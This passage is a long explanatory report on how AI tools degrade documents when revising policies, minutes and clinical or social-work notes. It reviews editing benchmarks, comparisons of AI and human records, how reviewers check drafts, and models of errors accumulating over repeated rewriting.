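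The test covers 52 professional fields, with documents such as subtitles, sheet music and crystallography files. Each of the 310 work environments has a real document of about 1,500 to 3,800 words, usually five to ten reversible edits, and some related files that the model should ignore. The researchers tested 19 models, six of which appear below. A critical failure is a loss of at least 10 points in one round trip.

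| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a critical failure by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

The three best models lost about a quarter of the content on average. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 scored almost the same after one round trip but were 16 points apart at the end, so a short test is a poor guide to how a model will perform over many edits.

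The loss slowed as the edits went on. GPT-5.4 kept 94.3% after the first round trip. At that rate, it would have kept about 56% after ten, but it kept 71.5%, an average loss of 3.3% per round trip. When the researchers extended the test to 100 interactions, its score kept falling and ended just below 59%.

Repetition probably explains part of the slowdown. Most documents had fewer than ten different edits, so the later round trips reused earlier ones. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.4 kept about 87% when it repeated a single edit ten times and 67% when it rotated through several. A council that updates the same figure in a policy every year should therefore expect less damage than one that reorganises the policy, changes its format and merges it with another. The averages may also hide differences between documents, since one that the model has already badly damaged has little intact content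 left to damage.

The damage also came mostly in large steps. Laban and colleagues found that critical failures accounted for at least 80% of the total loss in every model, and they explicitly reject "death by a thousand cuts" as an explanation. This counts against using DELEGATE-52 as evidence that tiny changes accumulate into drift. However, the scores may not capture the harm from small changes well. Altering one "must" in a long policy might lower the score by a fraction of a point, even if it removed an important duty.

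Large errors can be hard to spot. When weaker models such as GPT-4o damaged a document, they mostly deleted content, which a reader might notice because the document shrinks. With Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, deletion explained only about a quarter of the loss, and the rest was content that was still there but wrong.

General-purpose checks missed much of this. The researchers compared their own detailed scores with several generic measures, including word overlap and an LLM judge. On the harder cases, where the two versions were of similar length, GPT-5.4 was the best judge, but its ratings had a correlation of only 0.47 with the detailed scores, which means they explained about 22% of the variation. LLM judges tended to give high ratings to documents that looked right but contained serious errors. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the detailed scores. Still, an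 organisation shouldn't treat a good rating from an LLM as proof that a revised policy is intact.

### How far the test applies to policies

DELEGATE-52 focuses on specialised formats and excludes "generic office documents", so it probably contains no ordinary policies to revise. An expense reimbursement policy appears in the accounting example, but only as one of the files that the model should ignore.

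Policies might be harder for models than the average document in the test. Models did best with computer code, and Python was the only field in which most of them kept at least 98% of the content. They did worse with natural prose and varied vocabulary, and with longer documents. In an experiment on five types of document, GPT-5.4 kept 91.4% of the content after 20 interactions when documents were about 1,000 tokens long, but only 59.9% when they were about 10,000 tokens, and many policies are longer than that.

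On the other hand, nobody reviewed the documents between edits. In an organisation, someone might notice that half a policy was missing and restore the last approved version, which a proper version history would make easy. The test also required every edit to be reversible, so it provides little evidence about one of the most common requests, rewriting a policy in plain English, which has no single correct result and no exact inverse.

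The test of editing tools was also limited, because it included no tool for replacing a single passage. The researchers gave four GPT models tools to read, write and delete files and to run Python code. All four did worse than without the tools, and GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. A model could replace a passage by writing a short program, but GPT-5.4 used code for only 45% of its edits and mostly wrote out files for the rest. The result shows that access to basic tools is not enough, but it leaves open whether a well-designed editor would work.

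After the paper attracted attention, Microsoft made a similar point in *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking and a simplified set of tools. It adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification steps and software built for particular tasks. These are fair reasons not to treat a 25% loss as a forecast for any real office, but Microsoft gives no figures for how much damage those safeguards prevent.

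No DELEGATE-52 scores seem to be available for models released since the paper. Newer models would probably score higher, since OpenAI's models went from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months. Recent models already do very well on some short editing tests. On NC-Bench's *Text Editing*, 200 models average 95.6% for preserving text, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 100%. But that benchmark has only 18 scenarios, and short tests may not predict how models do over repeated edits, since GPT-5.4 also looked good after its first round trip.

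### Newer agents and office files

The best evidence on recent products comes from Wu and Wu, who tested three AI agents on spreadsheets, presentations and documents in September 2026. The agents were WorkBuddy, Doubao and OpenAI's Codex, which is listed in the records as running a GPT-6 model. Each of the 170 tasks specified what had to change and what had to stay the same, and an agent passed a task only if it met every requirement.

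| Tasks | Codex | WorkBuddy | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (50) | 42 | 43 | 29 |
| Medium (70) | 44 | 37 | 35 |
| Hard (50) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In one medium task, WorkBuddy over-edited a document. It changed a deadline to 30 days after acceptance, as instructed, but also removed the requirement for a compliant invoice. A reviewer who checked only for the new deadline would have approved the document. In another medium task, WorkBuddy under-edited. It correctly changed a rule so that a delay of 15 minutes or more counted as late, but left a flight delayed by exactly 15 minutes listed as on time.

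Even when the AI made every requested change, it sometimes altered something that should have stayed the same. Codex made all the required changes in 49 of the medium tasks, but failed a check for unwanted changes in five of those. WorkBuddy made all the required changes in 45 and failed such a check in eight of them.

The pass rates probably exaggerate the problem. Software checked the work, and people have not validated its results. Some of the failures were trivial. All eight of Codex's failures on the easy tasks came from a hidden worksheet becoming visible. In one medium task, the checker rejected a chart value because it was more exact than the rounded reference answer. The hard tasks each involved three linked files, and a single failed check failed the whole task, so a score of zero does not mean the work was useless. The missing invoice condition is stronger evidence because the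 test records include the text that WorkBuddy produced.

### Rules that AI has already helped to write

Governments are using AI to draft rules with much more serious consequences than an expenses policy. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, citing department records and interviews with six employees. One of the employees said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished.

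The department's top lawyer, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that getting a draft rule from Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. He wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to notes of the meeting. A presenter had told staff in December that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a regulation.

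At that demonstration, the presenter typed in a topic and Gemini produced what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency sets out a planned rule. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, which is the rule itself rather than the explanation of it. This was only a demonstration from a few keywords, and staff would presumably notice such a large gap in a real draft. Another employee had the impression that the presenter expected staff to become proofreaders.

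Outsiders can't easily find out which rules began as AI drafts. The administrative law scholar Bridget Dooling writes that US agencies are using AI to write regulations but do not acknowledge it for specific rules (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). Anyone who wants to challenge a rule because the agency misused AI would first need to know that the agency used it. Without that information, researchers can't compare AI-drafted rules with others either. Former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn rules made with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

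There is less information about companies. In a case from about 2024, reported second-hand on downes.ca, a company admitted to Carly Holm, an HR consultant, that it had used ChatGPT to write its staff handbook, which had no section against harassment. Holm explained that if an employer has no such policy, an investigation into a complaint will look at the employer too. The handbook was a new document rather than a revision, but the case shows how a fluent handbook can be mistaken for a complete one.

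### Whether policies are becoming more alike

If many organisations use the same few models, their policies may become more similar. AI also makes it easier for officials to copy from each other, as the data centre ordinance in Kingsland, Georgia, showed. They did this long before AI, but they had to do more of the adapting themselves.

The evidence for growing similarity is indirect. When Hart and colleagues gave the same story prompts to models from two developers, GPT-4o used words of obligation such as "must" and "should" 7.6 times per 10,000 words and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used them 9.7 times, compared with 25.7 times for human writers. Switching to another developer's model may therefore restore little variety in wording. But these were short stories, and two policies can use the same phrases while setting different deadlines and giving people different rights.

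A direct test of convergence would compare both the rules and the wording of many organisations' policies before and after they adopted AI, alongside the policies of organisations that did not adopt it. Some convergence could be an improvement, for example if small councils started to include safeguards that larger ones already had. But one bad definition or missing exception could also spread to hundreds of organisations, and each would see its neighbours' policies as confirmation that its own was normal.

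### Invented citations and altered duties

LLMs sometimes cite laws or cases that do not exist. If a revised policy cites an invented regulation, a clerk can discover this by searching for it, even if she has never seen the previous version of the policy. If the regulation is real, she still has to read it to make sure it supports the policy, but she can use the citation to find it.

An altered duty gives the reader no such clue. "Staff should submit claims within 60 days" is a reasonable rule. The clerk needs two documents to discover the error: the old clause, which said "must", and the committee's decision, which changed only the number of days.

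Lawyers face the same problem when they use AI to polish their writing. Midwest Frontier AI's *The AI "Writing Help" Trap* discusses a recent Connecticut case, Kosel Equity v. MacGregor, in which an attorney did the research with other tools and then used generative AI to help with the writing. The consultancy built a game to show attorneys how hard it can be to spot the changes AI makes when it polishes a brief. Someone who has checked every source before the final edit may see no reason to check the text again afterwards.

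## How AI drafts compare with human records and what reviewers catch

People also forget objections, soften complaints and word their records to protect themselves. An organisation that stops using AI drafts goes back to records like these, so it has to weigh the AI's errors against those its staff would make. It also needs to know how many of the AI's errors its reviewers would correct.

### What people leave out of their own records

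Human records can be very incomplete. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI scribes in dentistry and other healthcare, cites a study in which nurses' written records omitted 50.5% of the patient problems that came up in conversation and 20.8% of the interventions. The nurses may have left some of these out deliberately, because they were trivial or already on file, but an AI scribe that recorded three-quarters of the problems would still produce a much fuller record.

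Lack of time is one likely reason. In CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Stephen Morgan, who directs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, said his council's children and families staff worked nine hours a week beyond their paid hours before it adopted a transcription tool. Supervisors and social workers used to interrupt their conversations to write down actions, and some estimated that note-taking took 30–40% of the time in complex meetings. Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which has warned about errors in these tools, accepts that responsible use might produce records at least as good as a stretched social worker's own notes.

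Staff also write with insurers and lawyers in mind. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as legal protection in case the diagnosis turned out differently. A neurosurgeon made sure notes mentioned enough weeks of physical therapy for the insurer to approve an operation, and others added detail to justify what they billed for the visit. These edits may all be true, but a record written partly for insurers and lawyers is not a neutral standard for judging AI drafts.

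### Blind comparisons of people and AI

In a trial in January and February 2024, Australia's company regulator (ASIC) and Amazon had Meta's Llama 2 summarise public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. Assessors who did not know who had written each summary gave the human ones 81% and the AI ones 47%, according to interest.co.nz's *The Australian Securities and Investment Commission assessed if GenAI is good*. They complained that the model missed one submission's central point, opened another summary with a minor recommendation about government procurement, and mistook legal professional privilege for a conflict of interest.

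Three of the five assessors said they had guessed that they were reading AI text, according to jmason.ie (2024), so the trial was not fully blind. An assessor who recognises AI text may mark it down for that reason alone. Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* noted that ASIC expected later models to do better. Llama 2 is now more than three years old, so these scores are only of historical interest.

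Human notes also scored higher than AI notes in a more recent comparison at the US Veterans Health Administration, by Ashok Reddy and colleagues. Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five standardised primary care visits, and 30 raters scored the notes on ten qualities without knowing who had written them, according to UW Medicine. HealthDay's *Lower quality scores seen for AI versus human generated visit notes* (2026) reported in April that the human notes scored higher in all five cases. They also scored higher on all ten qualities, and the AI notes were weakest on being thorough, organised and useful, according to EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes*.

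The widest gap came from a visit about back pain with a lot of background noise, where people scored 43.8 out of 50 and AI scored 20.3, according to a report reposted by Awesome Capital (2026). The recordings were deliberately difficult. Two included accented speech, and in another the patient and clinician wore masks, according to NEJM Clinician. Real clinics have these conditions too, so this is a fair test of whether a scribe can cope, but it probably exaggerates the gap for a quiet room. The vendors' names are undisclosed, so a hospital can't find out whether its own scribe was among the eleven.

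A smaller study found the reverse. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared clinicians' notes with AI notes for 18 outpatient appointments. The AI notes scored higher, averaging 37.06 out of 40 compared with 34.6 for the clinicians' notes. The table shows five of the qualities on which the notes were scored, each out of 5.

| Quality | Clinicians' notes | AI notes |
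|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.83 | 4.67 |
| Thorough | 3.94 | 4.56 |
| Useful | 4.33 | 4.61 |
| Organised | 3.89 | 4.67 |
| Comprehensible | 4.33 | 4.56 |

In the smaller study, the AI did best on thoroughness and organisation, two of the qualities on which it did worst at the Veterans Health Administration. The human notes may explain the difference, because clinicians who write up a recording for a study probably take more care than those with patients waiting. The smaller study compared the AI with everyday practice, which is closer to the choice most organisations face, but its 18 pairs of notes are too few to be conclusive.

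Family doctors who use AI scribes tend to agree with the smaller study. In the survey by Blease and colleagues, 55% of the 141 users rated the AI's notes better than standard documentation. But these doctors had chosen to use a scribe, and they were judging from experience rather than comparing notes blind.

O'Kane and colleagues cite another direct comparison, in which AI was less likely than clinicians to omit information but more likely to add irrelevant or invented details. An organisation that switches to AI may therefore have fewer omissions in its records but more fabrications. They also warn that quality scores do not consistently match clinical safety. AI notes tend to score higher for organisation and readability than for accuracy, so a well-organised note with the wrong dose can still get a high total.

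Meeting minutes are harder to judge this way because human raters have to read long transcripts. *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (2025) reports that the organisers of a 2025 competition for minute-writing software could not afford human raters, so they relied mainly on GPT-4. It scored the minutes for adequacy, fluency, grammar and relevance, but the scores for any two of these criteria had a correlation above 0.8. GPT-4 therefore barely distinguished between minutes that read well and minutes that covered the right things. A council can't assume that the clinical results, whether they favour AI or human records, apply to its committees.

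### One shared model and many clerks

Even if AI and human records are equally good one at a time, they can produce different archives, because different clerks' habits partly offset one another. How fully they do so depends on the number of clerks. Suppose the clerks a council might employ make hedged claims firmer by an average of β, with a standard deviation of τ between clerks. If *m* clerks each write an equal share of the archive, its average bias is β plus a chance component with a standard deviation of

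τ / √*m*

With 16 clerks and τ = 4, the chance component is typically about 1. If the council switches to a single model, the archive takes on all of that model's bias.

Suppose that half the clerks make claims firmer by 4 points on some scale and the other half make them weaker by 4. A model that makes them firmer by 3 is more accurate than any of the clerks, and might beat them all in a blind comparison. Someone who needs the minutes of one meeting is better off with the model. But an auditor who uses the whole archive to check how reliable the council's forecasts were would get a balanced picture from the clerks' minutes and an overconfident one from the model's.

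This argument is weaker if the clerks share a bias, because then β is not zero and employing more clerks does not remove the bias. The clinicians in Irvine deal with the same insurers and legal system, so their notes may well be biased in the same direction. If every clerk in a council avoids embarrassing the chair, a model that doesn't do this could improve the archive. The blind comparisons cannot show whether the human or AI notes are more biased, because they scored the quality of the notes and did not measure the direction of their errors.

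Many organisations rely on the same few products. Among the scribe users surveyed by Blease and colleagues, 86% used Heidi Health, and Parker reports that 85 local authorities were using the same transcription tool. The same product may still make different errors in different organisations, because templates and settings differ and a vendor can change the underlying model. Output also varies between products. O'Kane and colleagues report that when several scribes processed the same encounter, only 35.8% of their statements were consistent.

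A shared bias may be hard for any one reviewer to see. LSE described a model that played down women's health needs relative to men's, but a social worker who reads one woman's summary has no matching summary of a man to compare it with. Parker similarly says that a slight but persistent gender bias might be harder to spot than plainly inaccurate content. But once someone finds such a bias, the vendor can correct it for every customer at once, which is much quicker than retraining clerks in 85 councils.

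### Why reviewers miss things

An omission leaves no faulty passage for the reviewer to notice. In the depot minute, nothing in "The committee approved the proposal" points to Councillor Reid's objection, so the clerk has to remember it herself.

O'Kane and colleagues make the same argument about clinical notes, based on simulations in which serious errors persisted. They do not report an experiment comparing how often reviewers caught omissions with how often they caught equally important false statements.

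A draft can also influence how a reviewer judges it. Anchoring is the tendency to adjust too little from the first figure or account one sees. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A clerk who writes a minute herself has to work out what the operations manager said about savings. When she reviews the drafted sentence "The closures will save £2 million", it is easier to check only whether it looks wrong. It doesn't look wrong, because the manager did mention £2 million. O'Kane and colleagues warn that reviewers may check a fluent note with a serious error less closely than a rough draft. Before AI, a polished minute was some evidence that a person had written it carefully, and reviewers may still treat it as such.

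Reviewers' memories also fade. A doctor who signs a note the same afternoon can still picture the patient, but committee members may approve minutes weeks later, after several other meetings. By then, some may remember the draft they skimmed better than the discussion.

### The claim that review cuts errors from 63.6% to 7.8%

O'Kane and colleagues also report that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Their review article appeared in September 2026, but the figures come from Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, which studied 217 notes that American doctors had dictated in 2016.

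Doctors dictated those notes, with no LLM involved in the drafting, and speech recognition software turned the dictation into text. A professional transcriptionist then corrected the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared each version with their own careful transcript of the recording. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care.

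| Version | Notes with a significant error | Significant errors in total |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition output | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The percentages are shares of notes, so they do not mean that 7.8% of the errors remained. Most of the improvement came from the transcriptionists, who reduced the number of significant errors by 91%. Few organisations that use AI scribes have someone in that role. The doctors' own review, which is closer to what happens with an AI draft, reduced the remaining errors by about half, from 41 to 21.

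That could underestimate what a doctor would catch in an AI draft, since the transcriptionists had already removed the more obvious errors and the doctors may have relied on them. But the doctors also had an advantage, because they were checking their own dictated words rather than someone else's summary of a conversation. They were often slow to sign. The median time between receiving the corrected text and signing it was nearly a day, the average was more than four days, and one note went unsigned for 146 days.

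One of the surviving errors involved a doctor's prescription for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed. The software omitted "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor restored it, so the patient's next doctor would understand from the signed note that the drug was to be taken every four hours regardless of pain.

The study only weakly supports the idea that omissions are harder to catch. Signed notes contained 4.7% as many deleted words or phrases as the raw text, 3.7% as many insertions and 2.1% as many nonsense substitutions. The higher share of deletions left in signed notes fits the idea, but the doctors' own review reduced deletions by slightly more than insertions (24% against 18%). The errors were also mostly small slips in dictation, and nobody had to notice that a whole topic was missing from a summary.

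### What clinicians change in AI drafts

There is better evidence on what reviewers change in AI drafts than on what they miss. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared AI-drafted notes with the final versions for 200 patient encounters at Irvine. The notes came from 73 clinicians in 33 specialties. Software marked every changed word, and the researchers grouped the changes into 713 edits, each covering one or more sentences. The table shows the share of edits that dealt with each subject. The shares add up to more than 100% because one edit can deal with several subjects.

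| Subject of the edit | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Medical history | 18.9% |
| Social circumstances | 17.8% |
| Name, age or other identity details | 8.8% |
| Certainty | 4.1% |

Clinicians correct content as well as grammar. They corrected drug names and doses, changed a hospital admission to an emergency department visit, and added details that their specialty needs. They also caught some overstated certainty, often changing "due to" to "likely due to". In one note, after a test came back negative, they replaced a stated diagnosis of dermatomyositis, a muscle and skin disease, with a suspected drug reaction.

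Only 29 of the 713 edits changed the level of certainty. The drafts may rarely have got it wrong, or the clinicians may rarely have noticed the errors. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no recordings to compare the notes with. They also sampled only notes that someone had edited, so the results don't show how often clinicians sign a draft unchanged.

Reviewers can also remove information when they edit an AI draft. One draft included a patient's symptoms, "which she believes are related to her thyroid condition". Clinicians deleted clauses like this or replaced them with something they could verify, such as her current dose of thyroid medicine. They also shortened or removed details of patients' social circumstances, such as difficulty with transport. These edits make a note quicker to read, but the patient's own explanation of her illness may disappear from the record.

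In interviews, Guo and colleagues asked 30 clinicians why they edit drafts. Twenty-six mentioned making notes more professional or quicker to review, 25 mentioned precision for their specialty, and 25 mentioned billing, legal protection or matching the wording to the evidence. Only 17 mentioned protecting the record's accuracy, although several of the other reasons involve accuracy too. The clinicians also described some serious errors. One draft gave a patient her spouse's history of an organ transplant, and another included a discussion of someone else's chemotherapy, which the scribe had picked up when a nurse came into the room. One clinician complained that when she said "possibly this", the AI wrote it as definite.

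The interviews probably overrepresent committed users, because most of those invited had used the tool for more than 50 encounters. These users know its weaknesses well, but they may check more carefully than new users do.

The British survey by Blease and colleagues covers more people but relies on their own estimates. Of its 141 scribe users, 32% found errors often or always, and 14% considered the errors significant to critical. About 57% said they corrected errors often or almost always. While 41% said they corrected nearly all of the AI's documentation, 16% said they corrected a tenth or less. Some of that 16% may have simple consultations and good microphones. Others may be missing errors, which the survey can't measure because doctors can't report errors they don't notice.

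### How carefully social workers check

The Ada Lovelace Institute's study of transcription tools in social work found that checking varied even more widely. It drew on 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who had used the tools, but also with senior managers and outside experts. According to CASCAIDr (2026), a community interest company that advises on social care law, the study covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025.

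Most of the social workers liked the tools, Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, said in the CELCIS webinar. Some had halved the time they spent producing documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there. A few could finish work at five for the first time in years, and one used the time she saved to message children to ask about their day at school. Neurodivergent staff found the tools especially helpful.

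Checking time varied as much as the savings. Some social workers spent two minutes looking for glaring errors in the draft, then pasted it into the council's system. CASCAIDr reports that others spent an hour on it, and Bruff said that some went through the text line by line and saved no time. Social workers had no common standard for checking drafts, and Ontario's doctors did not have to confirm that they had checked theirs.

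Checking did catch some dangerous errors. The social worker whose draft contained invented suicidal thoughts removed them before the record reached the council's system. Another said the way her tool described children was "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it. CASCAIDr adds that AI text was often more formal and clinical than current good practice recommends, so staff could recognise it at once.

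The social workers were confident that they caught the AI's errors, so none told the researchers that any remained in their own records. But some had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' records. Those colleagues presumably thought they had checked properly too, so at least some social workers must be overestimating how much they catch. The study can't show how many social workers do this, and councils mostly can't either, because their evaluations tend to measure time saved.

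A second check by a manager may not help much with omissions. Dumfries and Galloway requires staff to edit every AI note, and Morgan wants first-line managers to make sure that records are personal to the child and don't look as though AI produced them. A manager can judge that by reading the note, but she can't tell whether it left out something the child said unless she attended the visit or listens to the recording. If staff rewrite only the phrases that sound artificial, later readers will also lose a clue that the text needs careful checking.

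The public seems to care a great deal about whether someone checks AI notes. In *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026) ran an experiment in which carers in England read one of three accounts of a social care assessment. The social worker either took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked its summary, or used the tool with no mention of a check. Meers said in the same webinar that when no check was mentioned, ratings fell on nearly every question, including whether the process was fair. When the social worker checked the summary, carers rated the AI version higher than handwritten notes for transparency and for providing enough information for a fair decision, but lower for privacy and for treating the person as more than a case.

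The carers were reacting to a statement that a social worker had checked the summary. The statement would be equally true whether the social worker had skimmed the summary for two minutes or read it carefully for an hour.

### Whether a draft changes its reviewer's mind

Reviewers are useful partly because they have their own memory of the event. If reading a draft changes that memory, a clerk might sincerely approve the sentence "The closures will save £2 million" because she now remembers the manager saying so. She might also support the closures more strongly in later discussions. This would be worse than carelessness, because telling her to check more carefully would not help.

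The editing studies can't show whether a distorted draft affects what reviewers remember even after they correct it, because they record what clinicians changed and why, not what they believed before they saw the draft. An experiment could test this by showing people a recorded meeting and randomly giving them an accurate draft, a draft with a missing objection and a firmer estimate, or no draft at all. Everyone would then write a final minute. A week later, the researchers would ask them what was said, how firm the estimate was and how they would vote. If people who had corrected the distorted draft remembered the estimate as firmer than people who had corrected the accurate one, the draft's wording would be the likely cause.

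*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* used part of this design in a trial with medical students. After a practical exam, 104 first-year students wrote their own notes before seeing any AI draft. Later, 47 of them revised their notes with the help of an AI note, and raters scored both versions without knowing which was which. Because the students had already written their own notes, the AI note could remind them of things they had forgotten without being their starting point. The trial measured the quality of the notes but not whether the students' memories or opinions had changed.

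According to CASCAIDr, some of the social workers in the Ada Lovelace study use the tool only to record the meeting and then write the report themselves. This protects their own account but gives up much of the time an AI draft saves. It would be quicker for the reviewer to spend two minutes listing the decisions, conditions and objections she remembers before she opens the draft. A clerk whose list included "Reid objected" and "review in six months" would see straight away that the depot minute had neither.

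## How small distortions build up in organisational memory

Suppose the committee approves the depot minute as drafted, with "The closures will save £2 million" and no mention of Councillor Reid's objection or the six-month review. The damage is limited to that minute if nobody uses it again, but other documents draw on approved records, and a small distortion can grow into drift in three ways.

One way small distortions build up is through summaries of summaries. An officer's AI tool condenses the minutes of a meeting into a line of a briefing for the chief executive, and another tool condenses a year of briefings into the annual report. Each tool works only from the text it is given, so it can't restore anything that an earlier stage left out.

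Many records can also contain errors in the same direction. If the model changes "could" to "will" in the planning and housing minutes too, the whole archive will overstate how certain things were.

Finally, AI search can retrieve earlier AI text as evidence for new text. Two years later, an officer who wants to close a third depot asks an assistant what the first closures were worth. It finds the same £2 million figure in the minute, the briefing and the annual report, although the last two only repeat the first. If three independent sources each had a 20% chance of containing the same error, the chance that all three contained it would be 0.8%, but with one source and two copies it would still be 20%.

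### How errors add up

Suppose each rewrite of a text shifts how certain a forecast sounds, on some scale, by a constant amount *b* plus a random amount of typical size *s*, equally likely to be up or down. After *n* rewrites, the constant shifts add up to *nb*, while the random shifts typically add up to only *s*√*n* because they partly cancel. The table uses *s* = 1 and *b* = 0.5.

| Rewritings | Typical random error | Accumulated bias |
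|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 25 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 50 |

In a single rewriting, the random error is twice the size of the bias and can easily hide it. The accumulated bias equals the accumulated random error after (*s*/*b*)² rewritings, which is four here, and is two and a half times as large as the random error after 25.

By contrast, averaging across separate records reduces random error but not bias. A bigger archive therefore makes readers more confident in a wrong average, even though the bias is no larger.

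Each time a document is rewritten, a condition such as the six-month review is either kept or lost. If it survives each rewrite with probability *p*, it survives *n* rewrites with probability *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.9, a condition has a 59% chance of surviving five rewrites, so a tool that seems fairly reliable at each step would lose about two in five conditions.

These calculations assume that the steps are independent, that every step has the same bias and the same chance of losing a fact, that each writer sees only the previous version, and that nobody corrects anything. Real records often break these assumptions, mostly in ways that slow the damage.

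Some facts are lost more easily than others. Suppose half the facts in a text always survive a rewriting and the other half survive with probability 0.8. The average is 0.9, but after 20 rewritings about 51% of the facts remain, compared with 12% if every fact had a 0.9 chance of surviving each time. Nearly all the fragile facts are gone by then, but the other half remains. Wording can also stop becoming more certain, since a sentence that already uses "will" can't become much firmer. Damage may also build up unevenly, as in the DELEGATE-52 editing test, where most of it occurred in a few large steps.

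If reviewers remove a share *c* of the accumulated bias at each step, the bias levels off at *b*(1 − *c*)/*c*. In the table's example, removing 20% each time would limit it to 2. But reviewers can only remove errors they notice, and *c* may be close to zero for a plausible sentence with a missing hedge.

The most effective remedy is to go back to the source. If whoever writes the annual report works from the original minute, the text is one step from the minute instead of two. *ConCise* (2026), a paper on AI systems that gather evidence over several rounds of searching, argues formally that a system that keeps rewriting one running summary gradually loses the facts it found early on, unless it happens to retrieve them again. The paper proposes adding each round's conclusions to the end of a list and never compressing them again. A council could similarly copy the exact wording of each decision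 from document to document. Once it has deleted the recording of a meeting, though, it can go back no further than the minute.

*MaxIM* (2026) also proves, under certain assumptions, that if each update to a running summary loses at most ε of the information relevant to the task, then *t* updates lose at most *t*ε. The earlier example stays within a similar limit, since the condition has a 41% chance of being lost, which is less than the 50% total of five 10% losses. But the guarantee covers only information that matters for the chosen task, so a summary meant to help staff carry out decisions could lose every objection without breaching it.

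### Experiments with chains of AI rewriting

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested repeated summarising on an invented 195-word article about a city council that had voted 6–3 to spend $4.7 million on renovating three libraries. In the article, a councilman who voted against the plan called the timeline unrealistic and said the budget was likely to increase. The researchers gave the article to Gemini 3.0 Flash and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model then received that message with the same instruction, and so on for 100 steps. They ran the chain 100 times and tracked 26 details.

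On average, 8.8 of the 26 details survived. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the text barely changed, as you would expect if some details are durable and others fragile. The city's name survived in every chain, but the vote count survived in only 30%. Hedges and the claims people had made, including the one about the timeline, had a half-life of one step. When the researchers asked the model at the end to write the message up for a human reader, it restored almost nothing that had been lost.

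No office summarises the same text 100 times, so the early steps matter most. A half-life of one step means that a hedge or an objection could easily disappear between the minute and the briefing. The experiment probably exaggerates the speed, because the model was encouraged at every step to drop whatever seemed unimportant, and the text shrank to about 50 words. It also used only one article and one model.

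In a second experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to extremely assertive. The originals scored between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 0 to 10 scale of assertiveness. After 100 steps, all ten had moved to about 4.4, so the tentative ones had become firmer and the assertive ones milder. Belem and colleagues, by contrast, found that the wording of X-ray reports mostly became firmer, with repeated paraphrasing turning "could be" into "may be" and then "are".

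If a model made a council's firm statements more tentative and its tentative statements firmer, the distortion would be hard to detect in an archive. If the two changes balanced out, the statements' average certainty would stay the same, and a check of the average would find no bias. But a reader could no longer tell the council's guesses from its firm findings.

Texts also lost differing points of view as they passed through the chains. A balanced text on data privacy began with three points of view, but its final versions had an average of 0.91, measured by counting keywords. The point that every option had a drawback appeared in all the originals but in only 59% of the final versions. People who read the final versions rated them as more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer facts, so the polish could also make readers less likely to look for what was missing.

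Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, studied these resting points, which they call attractors. They ran 50-step chains with six models and 20 starting texts, and measured each text's length, reading difficulty, positivity and toxicity (rude or disrespectful language). For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts the final value from the initial one:

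final = *I* + *a* × initial

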